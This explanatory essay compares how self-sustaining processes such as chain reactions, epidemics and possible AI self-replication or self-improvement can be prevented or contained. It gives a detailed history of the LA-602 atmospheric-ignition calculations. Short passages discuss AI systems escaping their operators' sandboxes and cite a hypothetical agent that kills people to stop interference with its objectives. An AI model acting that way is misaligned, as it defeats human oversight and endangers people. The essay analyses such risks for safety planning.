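# Whether Catastrophic Technologies and AI Systems Can Be Contained Once a Process Has Started

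## Self-sustaining processes, and the difference between preventing and bounding them

A self-sustaining process is one whose own products cause it to continue without further outside input. In a nuclear chain reaction, an atomic nucleus splits and releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. In an epidemic, people who catch an infection pass it on to others. A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. AI systems may add two more cases. In self-replication, a system makes working copies of itself that can do the same. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help develop more capable AI systems, which then help develop still more capable ones.

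Preventing a harmful process means keeping it from starting, while bounding it means keeping it within limits once it is running. Containment is bounding by human measures. Success at prevention does not imply success at bounding, or the reverse. Health services have contained many outbreaks they could not prevent. But nobody could have put out a fire in the atmosphere, so the physicists who built the first atomic bomb had to determine beforehand whether an explosion could start one.

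### Multiplication factor and generation time

The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new events that each event causes. For nuclear chain reactions, the University of Idaho's textbook chapter *Neutron multiplication factor* defines k as the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. Epidemiologists use a close counterpart, the basic reproduction number (R0), which is the average number of people one case infects when everyone else is still susceptible. A process grows when this number is above 1 and dies out when it is below 1, so 1 is the threshold at which the process begins to sustain itself. Nuclear engineers call a reaction at exactly this threshold critical. The US Department of Energy's *Reactor Theory (Nuclear Parameters)* (1993) defines a critical reaction as one that sustains itself while the number of neutrons neither rises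 nor falls.

Suppose 100 events start a process with a k of 0.9. They cause 90 more, those cause 81, and so on. The sum 100 + 90 + 81 + … comes to 100/(1 − 0.9), or 1,000, and the process ends. If k is 1.1 instead, the 100 events cause 110, then 121, and the sum has no limit. The fiftieth generation after the first is 1.1^50, or about 117, times as large as the first.

| k | Events in the 10th generation after the start | Events in the 50th | Total up to the 50th |
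|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35 | fewer than 1 | 995 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 100 | 5,100 |
| 1.1 | 259 | about 11,700 | about 128,000 |

Below the threshold, the total depends heavily on the distance from it. At a k of 0.99 the same 100 events lead to 10,000 in all, and at 0.999 to 100,000. Well below the threshold, few further events follow. In *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution*, Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013) estimated a reproduction number of 0.30 for monkeypox among people in the Democratic Republic of Congo between 1980 and 1984, which implies an average of about 1.4 human cases each time the virus crossed from animals. Every such chain of infection dies out, but human cases kept appearing because animals kept supplying new first cases. A process can thus persist for years without being self-sustaining, and the remedy then is to close off the outside source.

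Since k is an average, chance matters a lot while events are few. *Introducing the Outbreak Threshold in Epidemiology* (Hartfield and Alizon, 2013) gives the probability that an infection with a reproduction number (R0) above 1 still dies out by chance as (1/R0)^I, where I is the number of people infected at the time. The formula assumes a large population in which everyone transmits at about the same rate. With an R0 of 1.1, an infection dies out 91 per cent of the time from a single case, but the chance falls to about 1 in 14,000 from 100 cases. Variation between people makes early extinction more likely, because most cases then infect nobody and a few "super-spreaders" cause most of the transmission, but an outbreak that does take hold under those conditions spreads faster.

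The value of k depends on conditions as well as on the pathogen or material. Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019) stress in *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)* that R0 is not a biological constant, because behaviour and environment also affect it. They add that it is not a rate over time. A k of 1.1 means ten per cent growth per generation, but daily growth depends on the generation time, which is the time from one event to the events it causes.

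Generation times range from nanoseconds in a nuclear bomb to days in an epidemic. Atomic Archive's *Time of Reaction* calculates the bomb's generation time as the ten nanoseconds that a neutron travelling at 10 million metres per second takes to cross a uranium core 0.1 metres wide. The whole explosion takes about 80 such intervals, or roughly a microsecond. In *Inference of the SARS-CoV-2 generation time using UK household data*, Hart, Abbott and colleagues (2022) used data on infections in 172 households and estimated a mean generation time of 4.2 or 5.9 days for the virus that causes COVID-19, depending on whether their model linked infectiousness to symptoms.

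If k is 1.1, a process grows 117-fold in fifty generations, whether each generation lasts ten nanoseconds or five days. At ten nanoseconds each, the fifty generations take half a microsecond. A person needs about a fifth of a second to react, some 400,000 times as long. At five days each, they take 250 days, which is enough time to notice a disease, debate the response and close schools.

### Four ways a running process stays bounded

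Some processes have a natural limit, set by physics, fuel, hosts or cost without human action. An epidemic slows as it runs out of people to infect. In a bomb, the energy of the reaction drives the core apart, more neutrons escape through the gaps, k falls below 1, and the chain reaction dies out. The Nuclear Weapon Archive's *The Work On The Atomic Bomb* describes this as the designers' central difficulty, because the material had to stay together until a substantial fraction of the energy had been released. Even with this limit, the bomb releases enough energy to kill people nearby.

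Active control means adjusting k while the process runs. Operators of a nuclear reactor do this when they hold k at 1. Health authorities do it when they isolate cases and trace contacts, and epidemiologists call the average number of infections per case under these measures the effective reproduction number. To bring k below 1, the measures have to stop more than 1 − 1/k of the events that would otherwise follow, which is about 9 per cent when k is 1.1 and half when k is 2. Whether an outbreak counts as controlled is partly a matter of convention. *Investigation of the Efficiency of Mask Wearing, Contact Tracing, and Case Isolation*, a simulation study of COVID-19, treated an outbreak as controlled if it produced at most 5,000 new cases in the first twelve weeks and none in the weeks after.

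People build barriers, such as a sealed laboratory, a steel vessel or a computer without a network connection, beforehand to limit where a process can go, whatever its k inside the barrier. Barriers work without anyone having to notice the process, which makes them attractive against fast processes. But a single breach can let the process into surroundings where k is above 1 and there are no other barriers.

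After a breach, containment depends on people noticing the harmful process and responding to it. Two laboratory outbreaks of smallpox in Birmingham, England, illustrate how much early detection matters. Hartfield and Alizon put the reproduction number of the 1966 outbreak at 1.6 and calculated that about nine simultaneous infections were enough to make its spread almost certain. Britain had already eliminated the disease, and nobody recognised it until around the 45th case. In 1978 health workers quickly isolated the first patient and the one secondary case, and the outbreak went no further. Some infections allow less time to respond. From the UK household data, Hart and colleagues estimated that among people who developed symptoms, about 72 per cent of transmissions happened before the symptoms appeared.

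Delaying a response also adds more events than those that occur during the delay, because a process continues after k falls below 1. Suppose that, in the earlier example with 100 first events and a k of 1.1, a response lowers k to 0.9, which is enough to end the process eventually, whenever the response takes effect. If it takes effect in the 20th generation, which has 673 events, about 6,100 more events follow before the process ends. If it takes effect in the 50th, about 106,000 follow.

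A bounded process can still be harmful. An atomic explosion is strictly bounded and over in a microsecond, but it can destroy a city. A process with no limit in sight, on the other hand, may be slow. With a k of 1.01 and a generation time of five days, the number of events doubles in a little under a year, which gives people plenty of time to act, though they may not use it.

### Wiener's warning of 1960

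The idea that people might start a machine and then be unable to interfere with it predates modern AI. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), presented it in a lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in December 1959. He published the argument in *Science* as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He wrote that if we use a machine with which we cannot efficiently interfere once it has started, because its action is "so fast and irrevocable" that we lack the data to intervene before it is complete, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really want.

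Wiener's reason is mainly that people may not know when to stop a machine, even if they have the power to. People act through feedback, observing the results of what they do and correcting it. Wiener compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be sound but who cannot stand up because he receives no signals about the position of his limbs. An off switch is of little help to such an operator, who may learn too late that he needs to use it. Wiener granted that people might in principle eventually understand every element of a machine's behaviour, but that understanding could still come long after the machine had finished its task.

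He thought that learning made the difficulty worse. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, the checkers programs of the time could beat their programmers, using tactics and even weightings of strategy that the programmers had not foreseen. He thought it quite likely that similar machines would one day decide when to launch a nuclear war. Since nobody could train them on real nuclear wars, they would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might well win on points at the cost of national survival.

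Another of Wiener's examples shows that speed in his sense is relative. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Nothing in the factory is fast by human standards, and he could have shut it down at any time, but the bottles pile up faster than the information reaches him, and he cannot then unmake them. Wiener's machines are not self-sustaining in the sense of having a k, because a bottle machine does not make more bottle machines. His argument applies to any process that outpaces its supervisors, and a k above 1 adds to the problem because each generation of delay multiplies what they will have to deal with.

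He claimed that where interference with a machine fails, everything depends on what people settled before starting it. The weaker the containment, the more they must rely on prevention. Later retellings can obscure the condition in this conclusion, but he did not claim that nobody can interfere with machines.

### Prevention, response and resilience

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) offers a more general framework for dividing effort between preventing and bounding a process. It splits the path to extinction into three phases, with a layer of defence in each. Prevention lowers the chance that a catastrophe occurs. Response lowers the chance that a catastrophe becomes global. Resilience lowers the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction, for instance because people in isolated places or with years of stored food survive and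 rebuild. The response layer includes mitigation work that people do in advance, so it corresponds roughly to containment as a whole. Resilience differs from containment in that it limits the final consequence when nothing has limited the process.

One way to classify how catastrophes reach global scale is by how much damage occurs before anyone can react and how much the largest single step adds. An asteroid strike is a *large* risk, because its effects are global from the outset and there is no smaller stage at which to respond. A nuclear war that a few people start through a chain of command is a *leverage* risk, because the damage grows enormously in very few steps. There are few chances to intervene, but blocking even one step would achieve a great deal. An epidemic is a *cascading* risk, which grows through many moderate steps.

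Self-sustaining processes with a k above 1 are mostly cascading risks. They unfold in many steps, which give many opportunities to intervene, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues expect response to matter most for this kind of risk. They also note that these opportunities can be lost if the process hampers cooperation between the people fighting it, does not look dangerous for a long time, or runs on an extreme timescale. Very fast processes leave no time for a response, and people may be bad at acting on very slow ones whose harms will fall on later generations, as with some effects of global warming. The practical advice is to detect damage early, act on it quickly, and make sure that the process cannot disable the response, for example by keeping printed instructions for handling a power cut.

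The mathematics is brief. Let c be the probability that a given risk causes a catastrophe, g the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e the probability that the global catastrophe then causes extinction. The probability of extinction is the product

p = c × g × e.

Because each factor is conditional on the previous one, multiplying them does not require the layers to fail independently. Halving any one of the three factors halves p, so the relative change in a factor matters, not the absolute change. For example, if c is 20 per cent, g is 50 per cent and e is 1 per cent, then p is 0.1 per cent. Lowering e by half a percentage point halves p, while lowering c by the same amount reduces p by a fortieth. The authors therefore recommend asking which factor one could halve the most times with the available resources.

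A factor close to 100 per cent is usually a poor target for spending, because halving it may be much harder than halving a smaller one. Once a large asteroid has hit, for example, g is close to 1 and there may be little anyone can do to lower it, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies. Where all three layers have a decent chance of working, it makes sense to spread a large budget across them, because once the cheap improvements in one layer run out, money does more good in the next. A small budget may run out before that point.

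The formula also makes precise the claim that prevention is the only defence. The claim is true when g and e are both practically 1, so that p equals c, as would be the case if the atmosphere ignited. For most other processes, the claim requires separate arguments about g and e, and showing that the process would be hard to stop supplies only the argument about g.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out interactions between the layers, which could matter a good deal. For example, travel restrictions during a pandemic may slow the spread but also delay research on a treatment. Their framework also leaves open how to divide money between risks. It is best used to organise the estimates, since it supplies no values for c, g or e.

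### When has a process started?

In several important cases, it is hard to find the moment after which measures no longer prevent a process and can only bound it. The discussion so far has assumed that there is such a moment.

Operators start a nuclear reactor's chain reaction on purpose, so if that reaction is the process in question, everything that keeps the plant safe is containment. If the process is instead a runaway reaction, with k well above 1 and nobody able to bring it down, the control room's routine work is prevention. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues define prevention relative to the catastrophe, which puts the control room in the prevention layer. Anyone who defines it relative to the first self-sustaining reaction would call the same work containment. Both descriptions are correct, and the disagreement disappears once it is clear which process the speaker wants to prevent.

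People usually run a small-scale trial to find out whether something would spread before they do it on a large scale, but whether the trial itself stays small depends on the process. A lump of uranium below the critical size loses too many neutrons through its surface to sustain a chain reaction. This makes the experiment safe, but it also means that the experiment does not show how a larger lump would behave. If an organism can copy itself, releasing just ten individuals may start the full process.

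Reassuring results from small trials can also mislead. If an infection with a reproduction number of 1.1 is introduced ten separate times, with one case each time, the chance that it dies out all ten times is about 39 per cent by Hartfield and Alizon's formula. A researcher who saw this could easily conclude that the infection was unable to spread. The size of the test population also matters. For an outbreak to reach the size at which chance extinction becomes unlikely, the reproduction number has to exceed 1.34 among 100 hosts, but only 1.06 among 10,000. A process that sustains itself in the world at large may therefore fail to do so in the trial.

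With an AI system, the process could be said to start at any of at least three points, including training, when the system acquires its abilities and tendencies; deployment, when people begin to use it; and escape, when it or a copy of it runs somewhere its operators do not control. Whether a safeguard counts as prevention or containment depends on which starting point is chosen. For example, a sandbox, an isolated computing environment in which developers run a system they do not fully trust, is containment if the process starts with training but prevention if it starts with escape. People who agree on all the facts about the sandbox may therefore still disagree on whether "prevention is the only defence" against dangerous AI.

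Wiener's war-game machine suggests why training is a serious candidate. The fault lies in the rules of the game from which the machine learned, and the harm occurs in use, possibly years later, so checks at deployment would come after the fault but before the harm. The AI example in *Defence in Depth* places the danger earlier. In it, unforeseen rapid learning produces an agent that kills people to pre-empt interference with its objectives. If the system became dangerous and acted while it was still learning, a review at the end of training would come too late. *Defence in Depth* classifies this as an "unseen" risk, meaning that its creators are unaware of the possible harm, and by the paper's definitions it would become an accident risk as soon as the developers foresaw it. The paper leaves open whether the risk would scale by leverage (through one sudden algorithmic improvement) or as a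 rapid cascade. This matters for containment because only a cascade offers a series of points at which to intervene.

Where a process starts depends on which process is meant. For self-replication, the natural starting point is the first copy that can go on copying without its operators' help, and k is the average number of further copies that each copy makes. A trained model stored on a disk has a k of zero, however capable it is. Recursive self-improvement starts when the contributions of AI systems keep progress going. The relevant quantity is less direct here, and growth models of AI research use a returns parameter, r, an exponent that expresses how strongly present capability speeds further progress. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A single system could cause it without any copying or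 improvement. Plans for stopping a system that has already left its operators' control apply only from that point on, when the measures taken during training and deployment have already worked or failed.

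## Could a nuclear bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The physicists who designed the first atomic bomb had to consider whether its heat could start a nuclear reaction in the air that would spread around the Earth. The reaction would have been fusion, in which light atomic nuclei collide, merge and release energy, and its fuel would have been nitrogen, which makes up most of the atmosphere. If fusion in one region heated the air next to it enough to start fusion there too, the reaction would continue for as long as there was fuel. The calculations that followed compare the energy this reaction would gain with the energy it would lose, and they are the best-documented attempt to show in advance that a catastrophic process cannot start.

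### Fears before the bomb

The fear is older than the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938. In his Nobel lecture *Mass Spectra and Isotopes* (1922), the British chemist Francis Aston pointed out that turning hydrogen into helium would release enormous energy, because a helium atom weighs slightly less than the hydrogen that forms it. He thought people might one day learn to release this energy, but saw a remote possibility that it would be uncontrollable and detonate everything nearby. All the hydrogen on Earth might then react at once, and the explosion would look like a new star from elsewhere in the universe.

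Thirteen years later, Irène Joliot-Curie and Frédéric Joliot shared the chemistry prize for making new radioactive elements. In her half of their lecture (Musée Curie, *Conférence Nobel*, 1935, in French), Joliot-Curie described such transmutations as true chemical reactions that affect the nucleus. Joliot (1935), in *Chemical Evidence of the Transmutation of Elements*, suggested that scientists might achieve explosive transmutations that spread through matter as chemical chain reactions do. He worried about what would follow if the reaction reached all the elements of the planet, and wondered whether stars that suddenly flare up had undergone something similar. He hoped that whoever tried it would take the necessary precautions.

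Neither man named a reaction that could spread in this way, so nobody could yet check the idea by calculation.

Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, described a similar worry in Germany. In his memoir *Inside the Third Reich*, published in German in 1969, he recalled asking Werner Heisenberg, the best-known physicist in the German uranium project, about the danger in 1942. Speer wanted to know whether scientists could keep nuclear fission under control with absolute certainty, or whether it might continue as a chain reaction. Heisenberg gave him no final answer. Speer added that Hitler was not pleased by the thought that the Earth under his rule might become a glowing star. According to Speer, Germany dropped the project in the autumn of 1942 after the physicists told him not to expect a weapon for three or four years. Some retellings instead attribute the decision to Hitler's fear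 of such a disaster. Speer was writing more than two decades after the event, and his question did not distinguish a chain reaction in uranium from the ignition of the atmosphere. A chain reaction in uranium ends when the uranium flies apart, whatever happens in the surrounding air.

### Teller's question and Bethe's first answer

The American discussion began in the summer of 1942, when J. Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group of theorists in Berkeley to work on the design of an atomic bomb. One of them, Hans Bethe, was an authority on fusion in stars and later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the bomb. He described the episode in a 1991 interview, which is transcribed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. The group had been discussing whether the heat of an atomic bomb could ignite a vessel of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen.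 Edward Teller then asked about the air, where two nitrogen nuclei might collide, turn into oxygen and carbon, and release a lot of energy.

Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to travel by train to see Arthur Compton, a leading expert on radiation who directed the project's laboratory in Chicago. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), they talked at Compton's lakeside holiday home in Michigan and agreed that they needed more experiments to confirm that the air would not ignite. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* reports that Compton remembered the hydrogen in the oceans as a second concern.

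Meanwhile, Bethe worked out how often two nitrogen nuclei would get close enough to react. All nuclei carry positive charge and repel one another, so they fuse only if they collide fast enough to overcome this repulsion or, more rarely, to tunnel through it (a quantum effect). A nitrogen nucleus has seven units of charge and a deuterium nucleus has one, so two nitrogen nuclei repel each other 49 times as strongly as two deuterium nuclei at the same distance. Bethe found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", and he recalled that Teller soon agreed, as did Oppenheimer on his return. The physicists later found that even liquid deuterium, which they had expected in 1942 to ignite easily, was very hard to ignite with an atomic bomb.

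Bethe's argument depends on how hot the air gets. Wiescher and Langanke put the temperature at a few million degrees, at which nitrogen nuclei move much too slowly to fuse at any significant rate. This rules out ignition by the first bombs, but leaves open whether a far more powerful bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller examined that question in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602), a secret Los Alamos report of August 1946.

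### The energy balance in burning air

A fire in the atmosphere could spread only if each newly heated region of air produced energy faster than it lost it. The three men therefore calculated both rates for any temperature the air might reach. Where they did not know a quantity, they deliberately chose a value that overstated the danger.

The physicists first chose which reaction to study. Oxygen and the rare gases in the air are more stable than nitrogen and would release comparatively little energy. The most worrying reaction between two nitrogen nuclei produces a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus) and releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). Burning one molecule of an ordinary fuel releases only a few electronvolts. Two nitrogen nuclei can also merge completely and emit gamma rays. This releases more energy, but it happens rarely, and the gamma rays would carry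 the energy away. The calculation assumed that every reaction released the full 17.7 MeV, though many would release less.

They also needed the reaction's cross section, the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another. Nobody had measured it for nitrogen, so they assumed that nuclei react whenever they touch and used the geometric size of the nuclei, about 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). In one version of the calculation they applied this figure at all speeds, ignoring the repulsion between nuclei. In the other they reduced it for slower collisions, because slower nuclei are less likely to tunnel through that repulsion.

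The rate at which fusion produces energy, per nitrogen nucleus, is then

P = ½ × N × ⟨σv⟩ × Q.

N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air, about 4 × 10¹⁹. The term ⟨σv⟩ is the cross section times the relative speed of the nuclei, averaged over the range of speeds found at a given temperature, and Q is the 17.7 MeV. The factor of one half is there because each reaction uses up two nuclei. With a constant cross section of 2 barns, each nucleus would gain 0.42 × √T MeV per microsecond, where T is the temperature in MeV. At 10 MeV, or about 116 billion degrees, the gain would be about 1.3 MeV per microsecond.

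*Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* also considers whether other reactions could add much to this rate. A bomb over the sea could produce clouds of steam, whose hydrogen might react with nitrogen, but the geometric cross section for that reaction is only about 1 barn. Fragments from one fusion could also strike other nitrogen nuclei, but earlier experiments had shown that the cross sections for neutrons and alpha particles reacting with nitrogen peak at only about an eighth of a barn.

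The burning region loses energy mainly through its electrons. In air this hot, electrons have separated from their nuclei, and those that pass close to a nucleus are deflected and emit X-rays. This radiation is called bremsstrahlung, German for "braking radiation". Air is transparent to it, so the energy escapes without heating the air nearby. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" estimates this loss by following the energy through three stages. Fragments from fusion share their energy quickly with other nuclei and more slowly with the much lighter electrons, which then radiate it away. The electrons therefore stay cooler than the nuclei, settling at the temperature where they radiate energy as fast as they receive it.

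At every temperature, the energy losses exceeded the gains. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" calls the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor". It falls quickly as the temperature rises, reaching about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV, which the paper calls "disquieting". Burning air would therefore produce at most about 63 per cent of the energy it lost. This ratio of gains to losses compares energy rates, while the multiplication factor k compares numbers of events, but the threshold is 1 for both.

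The margin of 1.6 is conservative because "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" assumes the worst about both the cross section and the energy yield. The energy gain is proportional to each of these, so if the real cross section were half as large, the margin would double to 3.2. A bomb would also have to heat the air to 116 billion degrees for the margin to fall to 1.6.

### The bomb it would take

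Heating a small region of air to 10 MeV would not have been enough to ignite the atmosphere, because the fragments carrying the energy would escape the region. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller estimated that an alpha particle from the nitrogen reaction would travel about 57 metres before giving up its energy. The heated region would need a radius at least that large to keep enough of the energy inside.

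A sphere of that size holds about 1,000 tonnes of air, or 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. A nucleus at a temperature T has an average energy of 1.5 × T, so heating all of them to a temperature of 10 MeV takes 6 × 10³² MeV, even without counting the electrons. That equals the energy of about 23 billion tonnes of TNT, more than a million times the 20,000 or so tonnes released by Trinity, the first atomic test. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" estimates that at most 1 per cent of a fission bomb's energy could go into heating the air this way, which raises the requirement to more than 100 million Trinity bombs. According to the paper, a single bomb that powerful would have a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres.

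They saw that a hydrogen bomb might be more dangerous, because less of its energy goes into radiation inside the bomb. But even the largest ever tested, the Soviet Union's 50-megaton bomb of 1961, released less than 1/400 of the energy needed to heat the nuclei in the 57-metre sphere.

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" also considers the reaction that Bethe remembered from 1942, in which two nitrogen nuclei turn into carbon and oxygen. These fragments carry more charge than alpha particles and stop sooner, so a heated sphere of air about 7 metres in radius would be large enough. Heating it would take about 500 times less energy, which the largest hydrogen bombs could supply if nearly all their energy went into the air. Safety therefore depends much less on the size of the bomb and mainly on the air losing energy faster than the reaction releases it. The margin between energy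 lost and energy released is wider than for the reaction that produces magnesium, because this one releases less energy.

Less radiation escapes from the middle of a large fire than from a small one, so a large fire might still seem harder to put out. The paper gives two answers. The first is that filling the burning region with radiation as hot as the nuclei would take many orders of magnitude more energy than the fusion could supply. Trinity's fireball did trap its heat for a time, as Wiescher and Langanke point out, but at temperatures far too low for nitrogen to fuse.

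The second answer is that a larger fire also loses energy in another way. As X-rays cross a large hot region, they collide with fast electrons before they can leave, and on average each collision transfers some of the electron's energy to the X-ray. This is called the inverse Compton effect. The electrons lose energy and in turn draw more from the nuclei. *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* estimates that the effect would become important once the burning front had travelled about 100 metres, a short distance compared with the depth of the atmosphere. If nitrogen caught fire, the fire's growth would therefore help to put it out, which makes this a natural limit in the sense used earlier.

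They deliberately left out some effects that would have helped their case. For example, hot air expands and cools, which makes it harder to keep a large sphere at the required temperature.

### The authors' reservations

The report's conclusion is less firm than the energy balance might suggest. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller treated the burning front as a simple flat wave but allowed for the "distant possibility" that some less simple mode of burning could sustain itself. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, and that unlimited spread was even less likely. Still, they thought further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

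Their other reservation was that even if the reaction stopped within a few hundred metres, the shock to the ground and the radioactive contamination of the air might be a catastrophe for the whole world. By a rough calculation, if all the nitrogen within 300 metres reacted at 17.7 MeV per pair of nuclei, it would release about 1.5 million megatons, some 30,000 times as much as the largest bomb ever tested. They therefore had to show both that a fire would eventually go out and that no bomb could bring the air to the point where fusion released energy on this scale. The estimates of the heated sphere did more to show the second than the inverse Compton effect, which matters only once the fire is large.

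There was more experimental evidence for the energy losses than for the energy gains. Wiescher's *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics* describes secret wartime work at an accelerator at the University of Notre Dame, where physicists studied how electrons and radiation interact with matter. Some of the results remained classified, but Wiescher concludes from the researchers' later publications that the work confirmed Compton's estimates of the losses. The estimate for the nitrogen reaction, which determines the gains, was based only on the size of the nucleus and a theory of tunnelling. Wiescher considers it crude but probably a reliable upper limit, and the argument requires only an upper limit.

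### What the physicists knew before Trinity

LA-602 appeared thirteen months after the Trinity test of July 1945, so it cannot show what the physicists knew when they set off the bomb. Bethe told Horgan it was absolutely clear before the test that the atmosphere would not ignite, and he rejected the popular story that the physicists went ahead without knowing whether they would destroy the world. An OpenAI researcher repeated that story in 2026 when commenting on "Pacing the Frontier", a petition about the speed of AI development. Bethe said that while he watched the test, it never occurred to him that the air might catch fire. He was worried that the initiator, a component he had helped design, might not work. Enrico Fermi did offer bets that day on whether the atmosphere would ignite, but Bethe thought he was only trying to relieve the tension.

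Bethe was speaking 49 years after Teller had raised the question, and he got at least one date wrong, placing a 1959 interview with Compton in 1947 or 1948. Better evidence comes from a letter that Teller wrote to Fermi in October 1945, three months after Trinity. He saw "not the remotest possibility" that a hydrogen bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but added that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the physicists had then relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller was arguing for the hydrogen bomb and had a reason to make the earlier test look riskier. Still, the letter shows that one of the people closest to the calculations considered them less secure at the time of Trinity than three months later. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report on the question in 1943, which would show more directly what they knew, but the historian who looked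 for it found only references to it.

Some of those present still had the idea in mind. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the project's leaders, expected a quick flash and saw a white light that seemed to last for seconds. His first thought was that the atmospheric reaction people had joked about a few minutes earlier had actually happened. This was a momentary reaction to a frightening sight, so it is weak evidence of what he had believed beforehand.

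The best-known figure for this risk comes from Compton's 1959 interview with the novelist Pearl Buck. By her account, he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculations put it slightly lower. Horgan gives the odds as one in three million, which is nine times smaller, while Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* gives three in a million. AI researchers have since named a risk estimate, the "Compton constant", after him.

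There are good reasons to doubt that anyone calculated the three-in-a-million probability. LA-602 gives a ratio of energy losses to gains, which cannot be converted into a probability without also estimating how likely its assumptions are to be wrong. Bethe did not describe calculating a probability either. He said that Compton had seen neither Bethe's work nor Konopinski's better version of it, and that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. Most plausibly, three in a million was the risk Compton considered acceptable, and it was later retold as a calculated result.

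Daniel Ellsberg, a former planner of nuclear war who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, argued in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that the physicists had knowingly accepted some risk. He relied partly on David Hawkins, who wrote the official history of wartime Los Alamos and had discussed the subject with many of the participants. According to Ellsberg, Hawkins insisted that the theorists had never shown that the chance of ignition was zero, and that the experimentalists knew calculations could contain errors or leave something out. Ellsberg also found no evidence that the scientists had told the civilian authorities about the question.

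Hawkins was more confident than this in his own official history, where he wrote that "science and common sense" assured the impossibility of igniting the atmosphere, since physicists understood the repulsion between nuclei very well. In the same passage he left open a "philosophic possibility" of destroying the Earth, because matter can in principle turn into energy. Hawkins could hold both views if the first was about the nitrogen reaction and the second about anything that physicists might have overlooked. Bethe's certainty was about the nitrogen reaction, and there he has the stronger argument, because Trinity was far too cool to make nitrogen fuse at a dangerous rate, and physicists could see this without a precise cross section. Ellsberg's complaint that the scientists decided among themselves does not depend on the physics.

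### Oceans, hydrogen bombs and later calculations

The discussion continued after Trinity because the next tests were to take place at sea. In March 1946 the physicist Percy Bridgman, who would win the Nobel Prize later that year, wrote to Bethe about the underwater explosion the US Navy was planning in the Pacific. Bridgman admitted that he was no expert on nuclear physics, but he thought the argument for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked weak to an outsider. He also worried that the public might turn against science if it learned that the safety case was flimsy. That month Bethe published an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on whether air or water could explode. The admiral in charge of the tests assured the public that the bomb would not start a chain reaction in the water. Water is about a thousand times denser than air, but as Wiescher explains,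 hydrogen nuclei react extremely rarely with oxygen and release little energy when they do.

The experiments that LA-602 had called for began in the 1950s. Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator for them, and a young physicist named Alexander Zucker used it to measure how often nitrogen nuclei fuse. For security reasons, nobody told him directly why the government wanted to know. Accounts of his results differ slightly. Wiescher writes that Zucker confirmed Teller's estimates, while Wiescher and Langanke report that Zucker and others found fusion less likely than the geometric cross section implied. Both can be true if Teller's estimate is taken as an upper limit.

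Later measurements covered a wider range of energies. *Measurement of fusion cross sections for 14N + 14N* (1976) covers fusion from the energy at which nuclei overcome their repulsion down to about 4.6 MeV, where they can fuse only by tunnelling. *Reaction Cross-Sections for N-14 + N-14* (Kolata and DeYoung, 1982) reports measurements from 7 to 25 MeV, which include typical collision energies at the temperature where LA-602 found its smallest margin. Fusion levelled off at a lower value than physicists had expected from earlier work. The cross section probably never exceeds 1 barn, half of what Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed, so the real margin is at least twice as large as theirs.

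Neutrons from nuclear bomb tests turned nitrogen in the air into carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, and by the 1960s had doubled its concentration in the atmosphere. This nuclear reaction cannot sustain itself, because it uses up a neutron without releasing another. The extra production ended when the atmospheric tests stopped, and plants and other living things absorbed much of the carbon-14 that remained in the air.

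The public argument resumed in November 1975, when the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley published "The Ultimate Catastrophe" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Citing Buck's figure of three in a million, he warned that a nuclear explosion might still ignite the nitrogen in the air or the hydrogen in the sea, and he wanted someone to repeat the calculations on a modern computer. Bethe replied the following year. As Inside Science quotes him, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had been less consistent in LA-602, writing in the abstract both that a chain reaction was unlikely to start and that the scattering of X-rays by electrons would make one impossible, and they ended the report by asking for further work. By 1976 Bethe had better grounds for certainty than they had in 1946, because physicists had measured the nitrogen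 reaction, but he was also defending a conclusion he had reached in 1942. He opposed nuclear war, as Dudley did, but thought there were enough good arguments against it without using a false one.

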